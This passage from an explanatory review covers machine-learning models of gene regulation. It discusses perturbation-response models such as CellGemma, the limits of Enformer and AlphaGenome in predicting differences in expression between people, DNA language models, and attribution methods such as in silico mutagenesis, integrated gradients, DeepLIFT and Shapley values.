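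Small score differences between the other teams mean little. Third and fourth place were about 0.002 apart, but a team could shift its score by 0.004 just by changing how it generated individual cells from the same predicted averages.

According to DeepTech深科技, Arc Institute's analysis found that the leading models transferred shared responses well but missed what was specific to each cell line. When the same gene was silenced in different validation cell lines, the top ten models' predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. Random measurement error makes real responses look less alike than they are, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. Still, the gap is consistent with models that mostly copy an average effect from one cell line to the next.

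The models also predicted too many changes. In the validation data, silencing a gene typically caused a significant change in 22 to 44 other genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's between 122 and 136. All the teams did worse on U-87MG, a brain cancer line in which the typical perturbation changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines. David Burke, an adviser to Arc Institute, said at the award event that current models had not yet added much beyond a measurement in another cell line.

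### CellGemma

Google DeepMind released CellGemma on December 1, 2026. It is a language model that starts from the average response and predicts only how a particular case will differ from it. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained it on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, then fine-tuned it on ten datasets with 15,905 drugs, silenced or activated genes, immune signalling proteins and patient treatments. Park (2026), in *CellGemma*, a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, describes how it makes a prediction:

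1. The model receives a description of the perturbation, which is a chemical structure for a drug or a summary of known interactions for a gene.
2. It also receives two ranked lists of 1,000 genes, one for the unperturbed cell and one for the dataset's average response.
3. It writes a list of the genes that should end up higher or lower than the average response predicts, starting with the largest differences.
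4. A small network, trained separately for each dataset, turns this list into expression levels.

This design directly addresses the shared shift. The model doesn't have to learn the average response, so training can focus on the differences.

Wang and colleagues tested CellGemma in 32 settings that held out drugs, genes, cell lines, donors or whole studies. They report that it recovered 49 percent of the "achievable" signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent for the best published model that could handle most of the settings. The achievable signal is an upper bound on the correlation between predicted and measured changes. It is below 1 because repeats of the same experiment agree only partly, especially when effects are weak.

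CellGemma's correlations average 0.43 across the 32 settings, and predicting the average response gives 0.29, which implies a typical upper bound of roughly 0.87. The percentages make the predictions sound more complete than they are because they refer to correlations, not variance. CellGemma's 49 percent of the maximum correlation corresponds to only about 24 percent of the variance a perfect model could explain, and the average response's 33 percent corresponds to about 11 percent.

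| Dataset | What was new in the test | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe (drugs) | Drug | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Tahoe (drugs) | Drug and cell line | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| L1000 (drugs) | Cell line | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| K562 (silenced genes) | Gene | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| RPE1 (silenced genes) | Gene | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2025 Challenge (silenced genes) | Gene | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Norman (activated genes) | Pair, both genes seen singly | 0.74 | 0.53 |
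| TISCH (patient tumours) | Study | 0.28 | 0.05 |

CellGemma beat the average-response baseline in all 32 settings, as measured by the correlation of changes from control. Predicting the shared shift raises this score, but the baseline already contains that shift, so CellGemma's lead must come from something else. The lead averaged 0.18 in the 14 drug settings and 0.09 in the eight gene settings.

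The comparison does not settle whether deep learning beats simple but informative methods. Wang and colleagues list eight competitors, including GEARS and scGPT, but they leave out the additive rule and a random forest with Gene Ontology information. The additive rule is the obvious baseline when both genes in a pair have been perturbed singly, and the random forest is the obvious one when the gene has not been perturbed before. Only CellGemma and one competitor could run in all 32 settings, so a more specialised method may be better in some of them.

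Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells more vulnerable to CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack a chosen target. They screened 15,000 compounds on a computer for any that might raise the level of GPNMB, a protein on the surface of some tumours, and tested promising ones that were absent from the training data. Some raised GPNMB and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, but according to Park there was almost no additional killing in one of the three cell lines.

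## Why does deep learning win on DNA sequence, and where does it still fail?

Models of DNA sequence can learn from millions of independent examples, while perturbation models usually have a few hundred or a few thousand. Neural networks are the best tools for predicting activity from sequence. But they have done badly on the closely related task of predicting how gene expression differs between people, where a penalised regression on nearby variants is still hard to beat.

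### From letters to predicted activity

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, built an unusually simple sequence-to-function model. It reads 40,001 letters around the start of a gene and predicts the gene's average expression in the cortex of the brain:

1. One-hot encoding turns each letter into four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on.
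2. A convolutional layer slides 900 filters, each ten letters wide, along the sequence. At each position, a filter adds up its weights for the letters it covers, much like a position weight matrix. The network then replaces negative totals with zero.
3. The network averages each filter's scores over windows of 900 letters, leaving 44 numbers per filter. These show roughly where a pattern occurs and how strongly.
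4. A layer of 200 units combines all 39,600 numbers. A unit can respond to a combination, such as one pattern close to the gene together with another further away.
5. A weighted sum of the units gives the predicted expression.

The filters have only 36,000 weights in total, while the layer that combines their outputs has about 7.9 million. Training adjusts all these weights together, so nobody has to supply a list of motifs.

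Larger models stack many more layers and predict thousands of measurements at once. Enformer, for years the standard model of this kind, takes 196,608 letters of DNA as input. Its convolutional layers summarise the sequence in bins of 128 letters. Its transformer layers then use attention, which combines information from all the bins, weighted by relevance. Information from an enhancer can therefore reach a promoter 50,000 letters away in a single transformer layer.

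Even so, the simple network predicted average expression across genes about as well as Enformer, with a correlation of 0.57 versus 0.58. Patterns fairly close to the gene seem to provide most of the usable information for this task.

### What do networks add to counting patterns?

Older methods count short patterns. A k-mer support vector machine usually gives each k-mer, a string of k letters, a weight and adds up the weights of those in the sequence. Gapped versions ignore some positions, so slightly different binding sites can share a weight. Motif-based regression is similar but uses scores for known motifs as its features.

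These methods are easy to interpret, and they suit cases where activity depends mainly on which binding sites are present and how many. But simple counts discard the order and spacing of the sites, and a sum can't represent a site whose effect depends on another site. For example, transcription factors can help each other bind, and they compete for DNA with nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA wraps around. An analyst could add pairs of k-mers to a regression, but six-letter k-mers alone form about 8.4 million pairs, even before counting the possible spacings.

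A neural network can learn interactions between motifs much more easily than epistasis between variants, because the same motifs recur in many places. A network that learns how two motifs interact at one gene can apply the same weights wherever they occur together. With variants, it has to learn each pair's interaction separately, and only people who carry both variants provide evidence about it.

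### Millions of random promoters

The largest contest on this problem was the 2022 Random Promoter DREAM Challenge, described in *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (Rafi, Nogina and colleagues, 2024). The organisers made random 80-letter DNA sequences that had never existed in nature, placed each one in front of a gene for a fluorescent protein in yeast, and measured how brightly the cells glowed. This gave 6,739,258 training sequences. An earlier DREAM contest, described in *Prediction of fine-tuned promoter activity from DNA sequence*, had only 90 promoters for training and 53 for testing.

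Random DNA contains many binding sites by chance. A given six-letter pattern appears, on one strand or the other, in about 3.6 percent of random 80-letter sequences, which is roughly 240,000 of the training promoters. A given pair of patterns appears together in nearly 8,000, which provides plenty of data for estimating many interactions.

Many noisy examples are often more useful for learning general rules than a few precise ones. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* measured each training promoter in only about two cells on average, so the individual measurements were rough. Each of its 71,103 test promoters was measured in at least 100 cells. The Virtual Cell Challenge instead used many cells for each of a few hundred genes.

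All the best entries were neural networks, and 19 of them beat the previous best model, a transformer. The winner was a convolutional network, and the best transformer came third. The winner had 1.9 million weights, the fewest in the top ten, so it had more than three training sequences per weight. In contrast, the networks that Kelemen and colleagues trained on genotypes had far more weights than there were people in the training data.

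The experimenters had sorted cells into bins by brightness, so the winning team also took the unusual approach of training its network to predict the probability of each bin instead of a single expression value. When Rafi and colleagues combined parts of the top three entries, the winner's data preparation and training methods improved both of the other networks.

For some types of sequence, the predictions were nearly as accurate as a repeat of the experiment. The gap in r² between the best and worst models was up to 17.6 percent on natural yeast promoters, compared with 5 percent on random ones.

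Rafi and colleagues then retrained improved versions of the top models on human datasets of about 56,000 to 226,000 sequences. These generally beat an earlier convolutional network designed for the same data, and by more on larger datasets, but the transformer version had no advantage on the smallest dataset. Because the reference models were also neural networks, these tests are better evidence of which networks work best than of how much networks outperform k-mer methods.

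### AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome 2

AlphaGenome can read long sequences and make predictions for single letters, whereas earlier models could do only one or the other. Its convolutional layers compress the sequence for the transformer, and further layers then expand the result back to full length. To score a variant, a researcher runs the model once on each version of the DNA and takes the difference between the two predictions.

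*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest available alternatives in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects. It was the best model on 22 of 24 tasks of predicting measurements along unseen DNA.

These are rankings, and absolute accuracy varies widely. One test used 17,675 expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are variants associated with the expression of a gene. Statistical fine-mapping, which tries to separate causal variants from their neighbours in LD, had identified them as probably causal. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.39, but it fell to 0.20 when the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects and not their direction. For variants that affect chromatin accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is to proteins, the two correlations were 0.74 and 0.45 in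 people of African ancestry. Accessibility is probably easier to predict because it depends more on the DNA close to the variant.

AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, is designed to distinguish between closely related cell types. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe giving the model a second input that represents the cell type and adjusts how the network processes DNA from the earliest layers onward. They also added 3,977 sets of averaged single-cell measurements to the training data. The model can infer the second input from a cell's gene expression, so it can make predictions for cell types it was never trained on.

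In tests on single-cell eQTLs, AlphaGenome 2 doubled recall, the share of all causal variants that a model finds, at 90 percent precision, meaning that nine in ten of the variants it flagged were causal. It outperformed both a fine-tuned AlphaGenome and specialised models trained on the target data. This is a substantial improvement for researchers choosing variants to test in the laboratory, but recall could still be low, because a rise from 5 to 10 percent would also be a doubling.

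Google DeepMind (2026) has published AlphaGenome's predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. Researchers can now look up the predicted effect of any such variant a person carries, so errors in these predictions matter more.

### Predicting differences between people

In 2023, two teams tested whether sequence-to-function models could explain why a gene is more active in some people than in others. They inserted each person's variants into the reference genome, the standard human sequence the models were trained on, and compared the models' predictions with that person's measured expression.

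Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested four models on blood-derived cells from 421 people. They chose 3,259 genes whose expression was known to vary with nearby genetic variants. Enformer's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with measured expression across genes within one person, but the correlations for one gene across people were centred close to zero for all four models.

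The two results are compatible because expression varies far more across genes than across people. Suppose the standard deviation of expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 across genes but only 0.2 across people for a given gene. Differences between people then make up about 1 percent of the total variance, so a model could get all of them wrong and still do well across genes.

Sasse and colleagues found the same problem in brain samples from 839 people. The correlation across people between Enformer's predictions and measured expression ranged from −0.76 to 0.84 depending on the gene, with a mean of 0.01. Of the 598 significant correlations, 195 were negative. For these genes, the model had apparently identified variants that affect expression but predicted the wrong direction of their effect.

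Enformer's predictions for the gene DDX11, one of its best cases, had a correlation of 0.85 with measured expression. The predictions relied on a single variant, which fine-mapping had also identified as causal.

Both teams also tried PrediXcan, which fits an elastic net separately to each gene using the common variants near it. On 1,570 genes, Sasse and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer, even though PrediXcan's weights came from a different group of people. PrediXcan got the direction right for every gene it predicted significantly.

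But PrediXcan had a much easier task. It was trained on the same gene in other people, who carried most of the variants that mattered. It also didn't need to find the causal variant, because any variant in strong LD with it would predict almost as well. Enformer had to predict each variant's effect from general rules. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the elastic net as a minimum for how much of the variation DNA can explain, rather than as a competitor. The elastic net can't predict anything for a new gene or a variant absent from its training data.

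### Why is the direction so often wrong?

The models had trained on one reference genome, so their training data contained only one version of each stretch of human DNA. They learned to predict which genes are more active than others, but had no examples of how changing a single letter affects a gene's expression.

A network trained across different genes can learn associations that aren't causal. For instance, if a repressor often binds near highly active genes, the network may associate the repressor's motif with high expression. It would then predict that breaking the motif lowers expression, when doing so actually raises it. The network would still predict well across genes because the association holds there.

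In 85 percent of the 256 genes that Sasse and colleagues examined, five or fewer variants drove the differences in Enformer's predictions. When a gene's predictions ran in the wrong direction, the predicted effects of these variants almost always had the wrong sign. Most of the variants were close to the start of the gene, and most were not part of any recognisable motif in the model's attributions. The errors therefore look more like noise in the model than consistent mistakes about particular motifs. Huang and colleagues' results support this, since the four models often predicted opposite directions for the same gene.

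These models also struggle because they rely mainly on promoters, while differences in expression between people seem to depend more on distant enhancers than differences between genes do. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also found strong negative correlations for genes whose most important variant was nearby.

AlphaGenome predicts the direction of expression differences between people correctly more often than Enformer does. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, covering 300 genes. The correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was positive in 72 percent of combinations for AlphaGenome, compared with 45 percent for Enformer. AlphaGenome was significantly better than an elastic net in only 218 combinations and better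 than a random forest in 63, and both of these methods had higher correlations overall. Unlike AlphaGenome, they were trained on expression data from individual people.

### Does training on personal genomes help?

The obvious remedy is to show the model many versions of the same stretch of DNA. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Enformer this way, using data from the same 421 people that Huang and colleagues had used. They gave the model the DNA of two people at a time and trained it to predict the difference in their expression of a gene. Because the two sequences are nearly identical, the model has to attribute the difference to the few letters that vary.

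The results depended on what was new in the test:

| Test | Enformer after fine-tuning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New people, same genes | 0.28 | 0.06 before fine-tuning; about the same as linear models |
| People from a new population, same genes | 0.17 | Slightly better than the best linear model |
| New genes | No improvement | Similar to or slightly worse than before fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning mainly taught the model the effects of particular variants, which is what an elastic net learns. When Rastogi and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned network with a sum of variants, each weighted by the network's predicted effect for it, accuracy hardly changed. Shen found that a random forest significantly outperformed an elastic net in only 1.7 percent of about 378,000 gene-tissue combinations, which also suggests that most differences between people are close to additive.

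Motifs can interact strongly within a sequence even if variants have nearly additive effects across people. A person's variants are typically about 1,000 letters apart, so two of them will rarely fall in the same motif or in neighbouring ones.

*Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* reached similar conclusions with Variformer, another fine-tuned version of Enformer. Fine-tuning increased the share of larger-effect variants for which the model and an elastic net agreed on the direction of effect from 60 to 97 percent. But training on about 11,000 genes instead of 300 did not improve predictions for genes not used in training.

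Training on more people hasn't solved the problem either. Li, Luo and Huang (2026) increased the number of people in the training data from 50 to 250 in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*. Accuracy rose for genes in the training data but stayed close to zero for new ones. *BEND 2.0* (2026) found the same gap with a linear model. Compared with DNA shuffled between people, a person's own DNA improved the correlation by up to 0.062 for genes in the training data and by almost nothing for unfamiliar regions.

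A likely reason is that people share most of their common variants, so each additional person mainly adds variants the model has already seen, in a new combination. To learn rules that apply to new genes, a model needs many different variants in many different contexts, so counting people overstates the number of useful examples.

Training on more variants may not be enough, though. Rastogi and colleagues added laboratory measurements of over 200,000 variants to the training data, and predictions for new genes did not improve. The experiments tested 200-letter DNA fragments outside their normal place in the genome, so much of the relevant context may have been missing.

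Other kinds of measurement look more promising. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that models improved when trained on personal genomes paired with other measurements of regulatory activity. The benefit remained after they fine-tuned the models for new cell types and experiments. Li and colleagues also moderately improved predictions for new genes by giving their model each person's chromatin accessibility as well as DNA. Accessibility data make the task easier because they already reflect some of the effects of a person's variants, but they require an extra experiment for each person.

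Fine-tuned networks have one practical advantage over linear models. In tests by Rastogi and colleagues, the fine-tuned Enformer was better than they were at distinguishing probable causal variants from others near the same gene. A version trained from random weights did much worse, so this ability came largely from Enformer's original training on the reference genome.

### Can language models learn regulation from DNA alone?

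DNA language models train without any measurements of activity. Developers hide some letters and have the network fill them in, or have it predict each letter from those before it. Sequenced genomes provide an enormous amount of training data. They also contain clues about which sequences are important, because natural selection tends to remove harmful changes to those sequences.

Much of what helps a model predict a missing DNA letter, such as repeated sequences, may have little to do with gene regulation. Training on this task also can't directly teach the model which cell types use an enhancer, because nearly all of a person's cells have the same DNA.

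*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 pretrained models on 100 classification tasks in 13 categories by training a logistic regression on each model's embeddings, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Most were language models, but they also included Enformer, which was trained on measured activity. The table shows average Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification.

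| Task category | Best language model | Enformer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription factor binding | 0.647 | 0.698 |
| Enhancers | 0.505 | 0.539 |
| Mouse enhancers | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Chromatin accessibility | 0.728 | 0.711 |
| Splice sites | 0.652 | 0.586 |

(Splice sites are where the cell cuts RNA to remove sections that it doesn't need.)

Enformer led on binding and enhancer tasks but ranked in the middle overall. Its training data included measurements of transcription factor binding and accessibility, so some of the tasks closely resemble what it had learned. The best language model differed between categories, and picking the best of many models for each category somewhat overstates how well language models perform.

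Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and average score, but there were many exceptions. MutBERT, with 86 million weights, scored 0.11 higher than a model six times its size.

Pretraining did not remove the need for labelled data. The average score across all models fell from 0.488 with the full training data to 0.253 with about ten labelled examples, and the best model changed in 8 of the 13 categories. Ledneva and colleagues note that fine-tuning might improve the scores, and that the benchmark has few tasks that depend on distant DNA. The benchmark also ranks only pretrained models, so it doesn't show how much they improve on a k-mer regression.

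Another important baseline is evolutionary conservation, which measures how little a position has changed between species and can be calculated directly from aligned genomes. If a language model identifies harmful variants no better than a conservation score does, it may have learned which positions matter but not what they do. Conservation can't usually show whether a variant raises or lowers expression, or in which cells, so it is a less suitable baseline for sequence-to-function models.

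In the random promoter contest, two teams pretrained language models on the contest's own sequences and came 11th and 16th. These results are weak evidence about language models in general, because the letters in random DNA are independent, so a model learns almost nothing by filling in missing ones.

Li and colleagues ran more informative tests, training the same small network on embeddings from different models, using expression data from 50 people. Embeddings from sequence-to-function models predicted differences between genes better than those from language models. For differences between people at genes seen in training, the best language model, Caduceus, had an average correlation of 0.194, compared with 0.153 for Borzoi, the best sequence-to-function model. Caduceus did about as well as an elastic net fitted to each gene. Neither kind of model made reliable predictions for genes not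 seen in training.

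## How do attribution methods score the letters of a DNA sequence?

A letter's attribution is its contribution to the model's prediction. In a position weight matrix, this is the letter's weight. A sequence-to-function model has no fixed weight for each letter, because a letter's effect can depend on all the others. Researchers have to compare the sequence with another, such as a mutated copy or a neutral reference sequence, and different comparisons give different scores.

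### The main methods

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's prediction for the sequence x. Each xᵢ is one of the 0s and 1s in the sequence's one-hot encoding.

Gradient saliency is the cheapest method. It takes the slope of the prediction with respect to each input number:

score = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope for an input xᵢ measures how fast the prediction would change if xᵢ changed very slightly. Running the network once forwards and once backwards gives the slopes for all the letters. Researchers often multiply each slope by its input, which on one-hot DNA leaves only the slope for the letter that is present, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes. But a position in real DNA can't contain slightly less A, so the slope predicts a mutation's effect well only if the prediction changes almost linearly between the two letters.

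In silico mutagenesis (ISM) makes the mutation and runs the model again:

score = f(x with one letter changed) − f(x)

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) requires a prediction for each of the three possible changes at every position, so a sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 predictions and Enformer's full input needs about 590,000. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, call ISM the gold standard for interpreting deep networks in genomics. A researcher can also replace a whole binding site with random letters to see how much the prediction depends on it.

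Integrated gradients add up slopes along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score as

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x′ is the reference, an input that represents the absence of signal, and t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real sequence. In practice, the method averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points along the straight line between the two. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method therefore divides the total change in the prediction among the letters, whereas ISM measures the effect of one mutation at a time. One drawback is that most points on the path are not DNA sequences. Halfway along, a position might contain half an A, which never occurs in the training data.

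DeepLIFT also divides up the difference from a reference, but it needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio, Δy/Δx, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the unit's input and output between the reference and the real sequence. Multiplying these ratios and the network's weights back through the layers, and summing over all routes, gives a multiplier mᵢ for each input:

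scoreᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

When a unit's output has flattened out, its slope is zero, but the change in its output divided by the change in its input can still be positive, so DeepLIFT can pass credit through it. However, two networks with the same output for every input can have different DeepLIFT scores. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule, which justifies multiplying slopes, doesn't generally hold for ratios of finite changes.

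Shapley values come from game theory. Suppose a researcher starts with the reference and puts in the real letters one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. A letter's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

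Calculating exact Shapley values for M letters takes 2ᴹ predictions, more than a million for just 20 letters. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes several approximations. One samples random orders of the letters, and each order takes about one prediction per letter. Kernel SHAP makes predictions for random sets of letters and estimates all the Shapley values at once with a weighted linear regression. Deep SHAP is much faster because it uses DeepLIFT's backward pass, but it is less exact.

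Proofs show that Shapley values and integrated gradients are each the only method with certain desirable properties. These proofs don't conflict, because they consider different classes of methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the prediction is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 in the real data and both 0 in the reference. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it limits the prediction along the whole path from the reference to the real data. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice as somewhat subjective.

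### Choosing a reference

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values explain the difference between a model's predictions for a sequence and for a reference, so changing the reference changes what they explain. (Papers on integrated gradients call the reference a "baseline", which is unrelated to the baselines used to test a model's accuracy.) For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using either a reference that gives every position the average frequencies of the four letters or a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, with the scores averaged over the copies.

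Suppose a network predicts high activity for any sequence rich in G and C. The Gs and Cs in such a sequence receive much of the credit when the reference is average letter frequencies, but almost none when the references are shuffled copies of the sequence, because the copies contain just as many Gs and Cs. Shuffled references are therefore better for finding motifs, but they can hide the model's reliance on the overall mix of letters.

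A single shuffled copy isn't enough as a reference, because about a quarter of its letters will match the real sequence by chance. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score those letters zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, note that researchers have no agreed way to choose a reference, even though the choice can strongly affect the scores.

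### An example with two binding sites

A simple example shows what these methods can and can't reveal. Let a be 1 if a sequence contains one binding site and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for another site. The real sequence contains both sites, and the reference contains neither. The model might have learned either of two rules:

- Either is enough: f = min(1, a + b)
- Both are needed: f = a × b

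Under both rules, the prediction is 1 for the real sequence and 0 for the reference. The methods score each site as follows:

- **ISM:** Under the "either" rule, removing one site leaves the prediction at 1, so each site scores 0. Under the "both" rule, removing one site lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, so each site scores 1 (counting a drop as a positive score).
- **Gradient:** Under the "either" rule, a + b is 2, and the prediction has been flat since a + b reached 1, so the slope is 0. The kink itself is at a + b = 1, for example when only one site is present. The slope there is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the gradient is undefined, and software returns whatever value its programmers chose. Under the "both" rule, the slope for a is b, which is 1.
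- **Integrated gradients:** Along the path, a and b both equal t. Under the "either" rule, the slope is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Under the "both" rule, the slope is t, which also averages 0.5.
- **Shapley values:** Under the "either" rule, the site that goes in first gets all the credit. Under the "both" rule, the site that goes in last gets it. Each site comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5 under both rules.

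DeepLIFT's score depends on how the network computes the rule. A network can compute the "either" rule as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) and the "both" rule as max(0, a + b − 1), which equals a × b when a and b are each 0 or 1. For each rule, the unit's output changes by half as much as its input, so each site scores 0.5.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| ISM, one site at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
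| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, as above | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If the scores have to add up to 1 and the two sites play identical roles, each site has to get 0.5, no matter how much computing is used. A purely additive rule, f = (a + b)/2, would give the same scores.

ISM distinguishes the two rules, but a score of 0 for both sites is ambiguous, because ISM would give the same scores if the model ignored both sites and always predicted 1. Integrated gradients can distinguish these cases because they give 0.5 to each redundant site and 0 to each irrelevant one. Using both methods is therefore more informative than using either alone. But in a survey of 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found that 86 percent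 used only one method.

A direct way to identify the rule is to compare all four combinations of sites:

interaction = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under the "either" rule, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under the "both" rule, and 0 if the effects are additive. Real sequences can contain many sites, often at unknown positions, so researchers must first find the sites and then choose which combinations to test.

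### Clustering high-scoring stretches into motifs

An attribution map covers only one sequence. To find patterns that recur across thousands of sequences, researchers could look at the filters in the network's first layer, but several filters often share the work of recognising one motif. TF-MoDISco instead clusters the attribution scores, which reflect the whole network. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the procedure:

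1. Add up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence, and keep the windows with larger totals than chance would explain. Scores from shuffled sequences can show what to expect by chance.
2. Extend the best windows slightly on both sides, and drop others that overlap them too much. The resulting stretches are called seqlets.
3. If the model predicts several measurements, group the seqlets by which measurements they raise or lower.
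4. Within each group, compare the seqlets with each other and cluster the similar ones. Averaging a cluster gives a motif.

The comparison also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate the score each absent letter would get if it were present. Two imperfect copies of a binding site may contain different letters but have similar hypothetical scores, because the same letters would raise the prediction at both.

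The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of seqlets, so 10,000 seqlets make about 50 million pairs. The software therefore runs a quick comparison on every pair. By default, it runs a slower, more precise comparison only between each seqlet and its 500 nearest neighbours.

TF-MoDISco can show which motifs a model uses, but cutting the sequences into seqlets discards the arrangement of motifs along the DNA. TF-MoDISco also can't recover a site that the attribution method missed. If redundant sites score 0 under ISM, they don't become seqlets, although TF-MoDISco may still find the same motif in sequences that contain only one copy.

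### Inserting motifs into random sequences

Once researchers have a candidate motif, they can test it with global importance analysis, which Koo and Ploenzke (2019) proposed in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*. They insert the motif into many random background sequences and average the change in the prediction:

importance = (1/N) Σ [f(xₙ with the motif) − f(xₙ)]

Averaging across backgrounds largely cancels the effects of whatever else each one contains. In the two-site example, inserting one site raises the prediction by 1 under the "either" rule and by 0 under the "both" rule, while inserting both sites raises it by 1 whichever rule the model uses. Together, these results identify the rule, but a researcher who tested the sites only one at a time would wrongly conclude that a model with the "both" rule ignores them.

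Koo and colleagues applied the method to ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to short stretches of RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible six-letter pattern into 1,000 backgrounds, and the known motif, UGCAUG, had the largest effect. (RNA uses U where DNA uses T.) The effects of extra copies of the motif were additive, but two copies had less effect when they were very close together, as expected if the bound proteins blocked each other.

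For another protein, VTS1, the motif had a larger effect in the loop of an RNA hairpin than in its stem, so the network had apparently learned about RNA folding from sequence alone. In nearly all the experiments, a patch of Gs and Cs near one end of the RNA also raised the predicted binding. Koo and colleagues don't know why, but say many steps in the laboratory procedure could have caused it.

Researchers study the spacing and order of motifs by inserting two and varying the distance between them or swapping their positions. Koo and Ploenzke describe a study that did this with BPNet, a network that predicts where four transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells. BPNet predicted much stronger binding for one of them, Nanog, when another Nanog motif was nearby. When the researchers instead removed motifs from real sequences, they found that Nanog motifs tended to recur every 10.5 letters,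 the length of one turn of the DNA helix.

The method tests only the arrangements that a researcher thinks to try, and the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of motifs. Two different motifs, in either order and at 50 possible distances, make 100 arrangements. Testing each one in 1,000 background sequences takes 100,000 predictions. Three different motifs, in any order and with 50 possible distances for each gap, make 15,000 arrangements and take 15 million predictions.

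The backgrounds also have to resemble the sequences the model trained on, or its predictions may be meaningless. Koo and colleagues got similar results with seven kinds of background, but their training RNA was deliberately diverse, so backgrounds for genomic DNA may need more care. A related toolkit, CREME, avoids fully synthetic sequences by altering whole regulatory elements within a long stretch of DNA. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* describes using CREME on Enformer to find elements that raise or lower expression and to study how they interact.

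### Scoring pairs of positions

Researchers can also search a real sequence for interactions without choosing the motifs first. Mutating every pair of positions requires many predictions, however. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 499,500 pairs with nine possible double mutations each, so testing them all would take about 4.5 million predictions. Testing all triples would take about 4.5 billion.

*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduces Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), a method that needs less computation. DFIM changes one feature, such as a letter or a motif, and records how the DeepLIFT scores of all the others change. In the two-site example, b scores 0.5 while a is present. Removing a raises b's score to 1 under the "either" rule and lowers it to 0 under the "both" rule, so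 the direction of the change distinguishes the two rules.

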